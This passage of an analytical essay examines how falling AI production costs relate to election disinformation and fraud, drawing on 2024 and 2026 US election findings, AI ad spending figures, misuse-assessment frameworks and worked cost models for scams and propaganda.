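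According to anonymous sources quoted by Matishak (2026) in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, US intelligence agencies later found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election. Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. The finding may be weak evidence about whether those campaigns persuaded voters, because US intelligence agencies have used "interference" in their reports to mean attacks on the technical parts of an election, such as voter registration or vote counting.

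A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and months before the vote the FCC proposed its $6 million fine for the fake Biden call. Both may have discouraged some fakes.

### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms partly test that explanation, because some of the defences had weakened. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described declining cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry, while AI was giving foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deception. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that officials feared AI-planned propaganda campaigns, but added that it was unclear whether adversaries were using those tactics on the midterms.

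Developers had done little to make fake pictures harder to produce. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, tested six image generators in the spring and again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements.

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. An earlier total, in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), was $137 million. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

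These sums are a poor measure of how many fabrications there were, because a campaign that switches its existing television budget to AI-made advertisements adds to the total without broadcasting anything extra. Price can't explain who used AI either, since both parties could buy the same tools, yet 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. A more likely reason is that the two sides differed in what they thought their supporters would tolerate.

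Foreign campaigns left fewer traces. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A chatbot's answer may seem more credible than an anonymous post. But in a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the election. That figure may miss people who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot.

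NewsGuard found 32 false claims about the midterms appearing 432 times across 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Each claim appeared 13.5 times on average, so much of the volume came from repetition. NewsGuard did not classify all the claims as AI-made.

Nine days after the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to have affected the results, although experts thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. They may be right, but a forecaster who predicted an effect on votes and switches to trust after the election has made a new forecast. Testing it requires measures of trust from before and after the campaign. Bode and Groome describe survey data showing that election officials worry about AI's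 effect on trust, but those data don't measure whether trust fell.

| Warning | Did costs fall? | Did volume rise? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Probably not for text with a set message | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | None recorded |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Some campaigns used open-weight models | Not measured separately |
| 2024 elections | Yes | Less deceptive AI content than predicted | No sign of a changed result |
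| 2026 midterms | Yes | AI advertising rose sharply; the number of deceptive fakes is unknown | No visible effect on results; effect on trust unmeasured |

### Mistakes on both sides

Alarmists usually made the mistake of treating a demonstration as a forecast. A related mistake is to rely on the most frightening figure available. Five days before the midterms, CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* repeated the security company Doppel's claim that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. In Müller and Choong's much larger dataset, players recognised 61.3% of the fake clips from commercial services.

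Sceptics too quickly dismissed some uses, such as personalised AI conversation and software that runs fake accounts. A forecast for 2026 based on the $50,000 of AI advertising in 2024 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

The sceptics' central claim about elections has held up better. Hungary's April 2026 election is a useful case because the governing party, Fidesz, had money and friendly media, so production costs can't have held it back much. Yet in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Teczár (2026) asked two Hungarian researchers why all these efforts had failed. One election can't show that such campaigns never work, and a much smaller effect might decide a close election elsewhere.

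### How existing frameworks treat cost

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of a possible misuse into plausibility, performance and observed use. A misuse is plausible if researchers can get a system to do the harmful task even once. To assess performance, they measure how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the task compared with the alternatives. To assess observed use, they look for people doing it in practice and record who they are, what they do and how often.

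Cost belongs to the performance stage, where Goldstein and Sastry cite Musser's model as an example. They also cite a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often than the human-written ones. If the AI-written letters were also cheaper to produce, they would pass a test of performance, but a researcher would still have to find out whether anyone was sending them to legislators in large numbers.

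The last stage matters because analysts often guess wrongly about what an adversary wants. In the 1980s, US officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Observation can still miss careful operators. The framework estimates only the likelihood of misuse, so a threat model needs a separate estimate of the harm.

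Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a method for assessing "marginal risk", the risk that an open model adds to what already exists. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainty. The assessment therefore centres on the counterfactual cost. The method's weakness is the moving baseline that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

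Company and government frameworks focus less on cost. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among its tracked risks and graded models partly by comparison with human writing. The April 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the labelling code, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess.

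Google DeepMind and the EU define the danger mainly by its effect on people. A model that wrote ordinary lies at a tenth of the price, without making them more persuasive, might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold. The EU code does mention targeting large populations, which cheap labour makes easier. Anthropic's tiers are based on how many steps are automated, which comes closer to measuring cost.

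### Four entries for a threat model

A cost estimate is much more useful when a threat model also states the audience, the cheapest alternative, the next constraint and the expected change in volume. The table applies this to fake calls to a bank. The last forecast is a made-up example.

| Entry | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Audience and scrutiny | "Realistic voice clones" | A clone that a bank clerk accepts during a two-minute call |
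| Cheapest method without AI | "A professional impersonator" | An ordinary caller with stolen personal details, at about 17 cents of wages |
| Next constraint | None stated | Getting customers' details, and moving the money before the bank reacts |
| Response of volume to price | "Attacks will surge" | Halving the cost of a call raises the number of calls by 20% to 60% within a year |

Analysts know least about how volume responds to price, and price changes often coincide with other changes. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones from the company ElevenLabs after it introduced a fee of about $1 a month. Hardly any campaign would find that too expensive, and Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment account, which made users identifiable. An analyst who attributed the whole drop to price would greatly overestimate the effect of another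 $1 increase.

### A fraud and a rumour

Suppose a fraudster earns $100 from each victim and can choose between two groups. In a group of 10,000 people, one in 100 pays, so each message brings in $1 on average. In a group of 500,000, one in 1,000 pays, so each message brings in 10 cents. If each message costs 50 cents, only the smaller group is worth attacking, but if the cost falls to 5 cents, both are.

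Suppose a propagandist has $10 to spend on posts spreading a political rumour in a town with 10,000 readers. Other people have written 2,000 posts about the election, and each reader sees 20 election posts chosen at random.

| | At 50 cents each | At 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 10,000 | 510,000 |
| Victims | 100 | 600 |
| Money lost | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Posts spreading the rumour | 20 | 200 |
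| Readers who see it, if others post no more than before | About 1,800 | About 8,500 |
| Readers who see it, if others also post ten times as much | About 1,800 | About 1,800 |

The fraudster sends 51 times as many messages because the extra ones earn back their cost. The propagandist's posts bring in no money, so the budget determines how many there are. Their effect also depends on how much everyone else posts. If AI makes posting cheaper for rivals, advertisers and ordinary users too, the rumour's share of attention stays the same. People who see the rumour also may not believe it.

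The next constraint can also cancel the effect on fraud. If delivering each message costs another 10 cents, the total cost per message falls from 60 cents to 15, still more than the 10 cents that a message to the larger group brings in. The fraudster then sends no more messages than before and keeps an extra $4,500. A forecast based only on the price of writing would have predicted six times as many victims.

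### When harm doesn't need belief

The cost of a *convincing* fabrication is the wrong figure to use for a smear that works even on people who doubt it. Petrova describes a 2021 experiment by Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a fake video of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Viewers doubted the footage but still thought worse of the politician in it, especially if they had been supporters.

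For such a smear, the relevant cost is that of any clip that leaves a bad impression. At Fenimore Harper's prices that is 16p, so a threat model that used the assumed £3.20 for a convincing clip would overstate the cost twentyfold. The threat model would also need to specify when the clip is released, because most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. A clip released two days before a vote could matter far more than the same clip a month earlier. The experiment can't show how strong the effect would be in a real campaign, where viewers also see replies and other news.

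Some propagandists want viewers to know that a picture is artificial. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Indian creators often made AI's role obvious to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. One consultant had deliberately made a candidate's picture more cartoonish, and said that people who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Some American advertisements in 2026 seem similar. Xinhua describes one showing a Republican candidate hosting Iranian leaders who attack a Star of David with scimitars. Few viewers can have mistaken it for real footage.

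Based on interviews with creators, all in India, Daepp and colleagues conclude that legal and reputational risks held back political deepfakes more than cost or technical barriers did. The interviews are good evidence about creators with a reputation to protect, but people who make deceptive fakes for a living have good reason not to tell a researcher. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that these risks do little to restrain anonymous or foreign operators, and that fraud and sexual deepfakes did spread widely. Fraudsters are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little legal risk for them.

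In Taiwan, the main concern was volume. After the government mistranslated a satellite alert as a missile warning, accounts posted many messages about it, using AI to vary them. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared such campaigns to attacks that overload a website with traffic. The posts can crowd out other discussion even if readers believe none of them, so the campaign depends heavily on the cost of producing a post and hardly at all on the cost of making it convincing.
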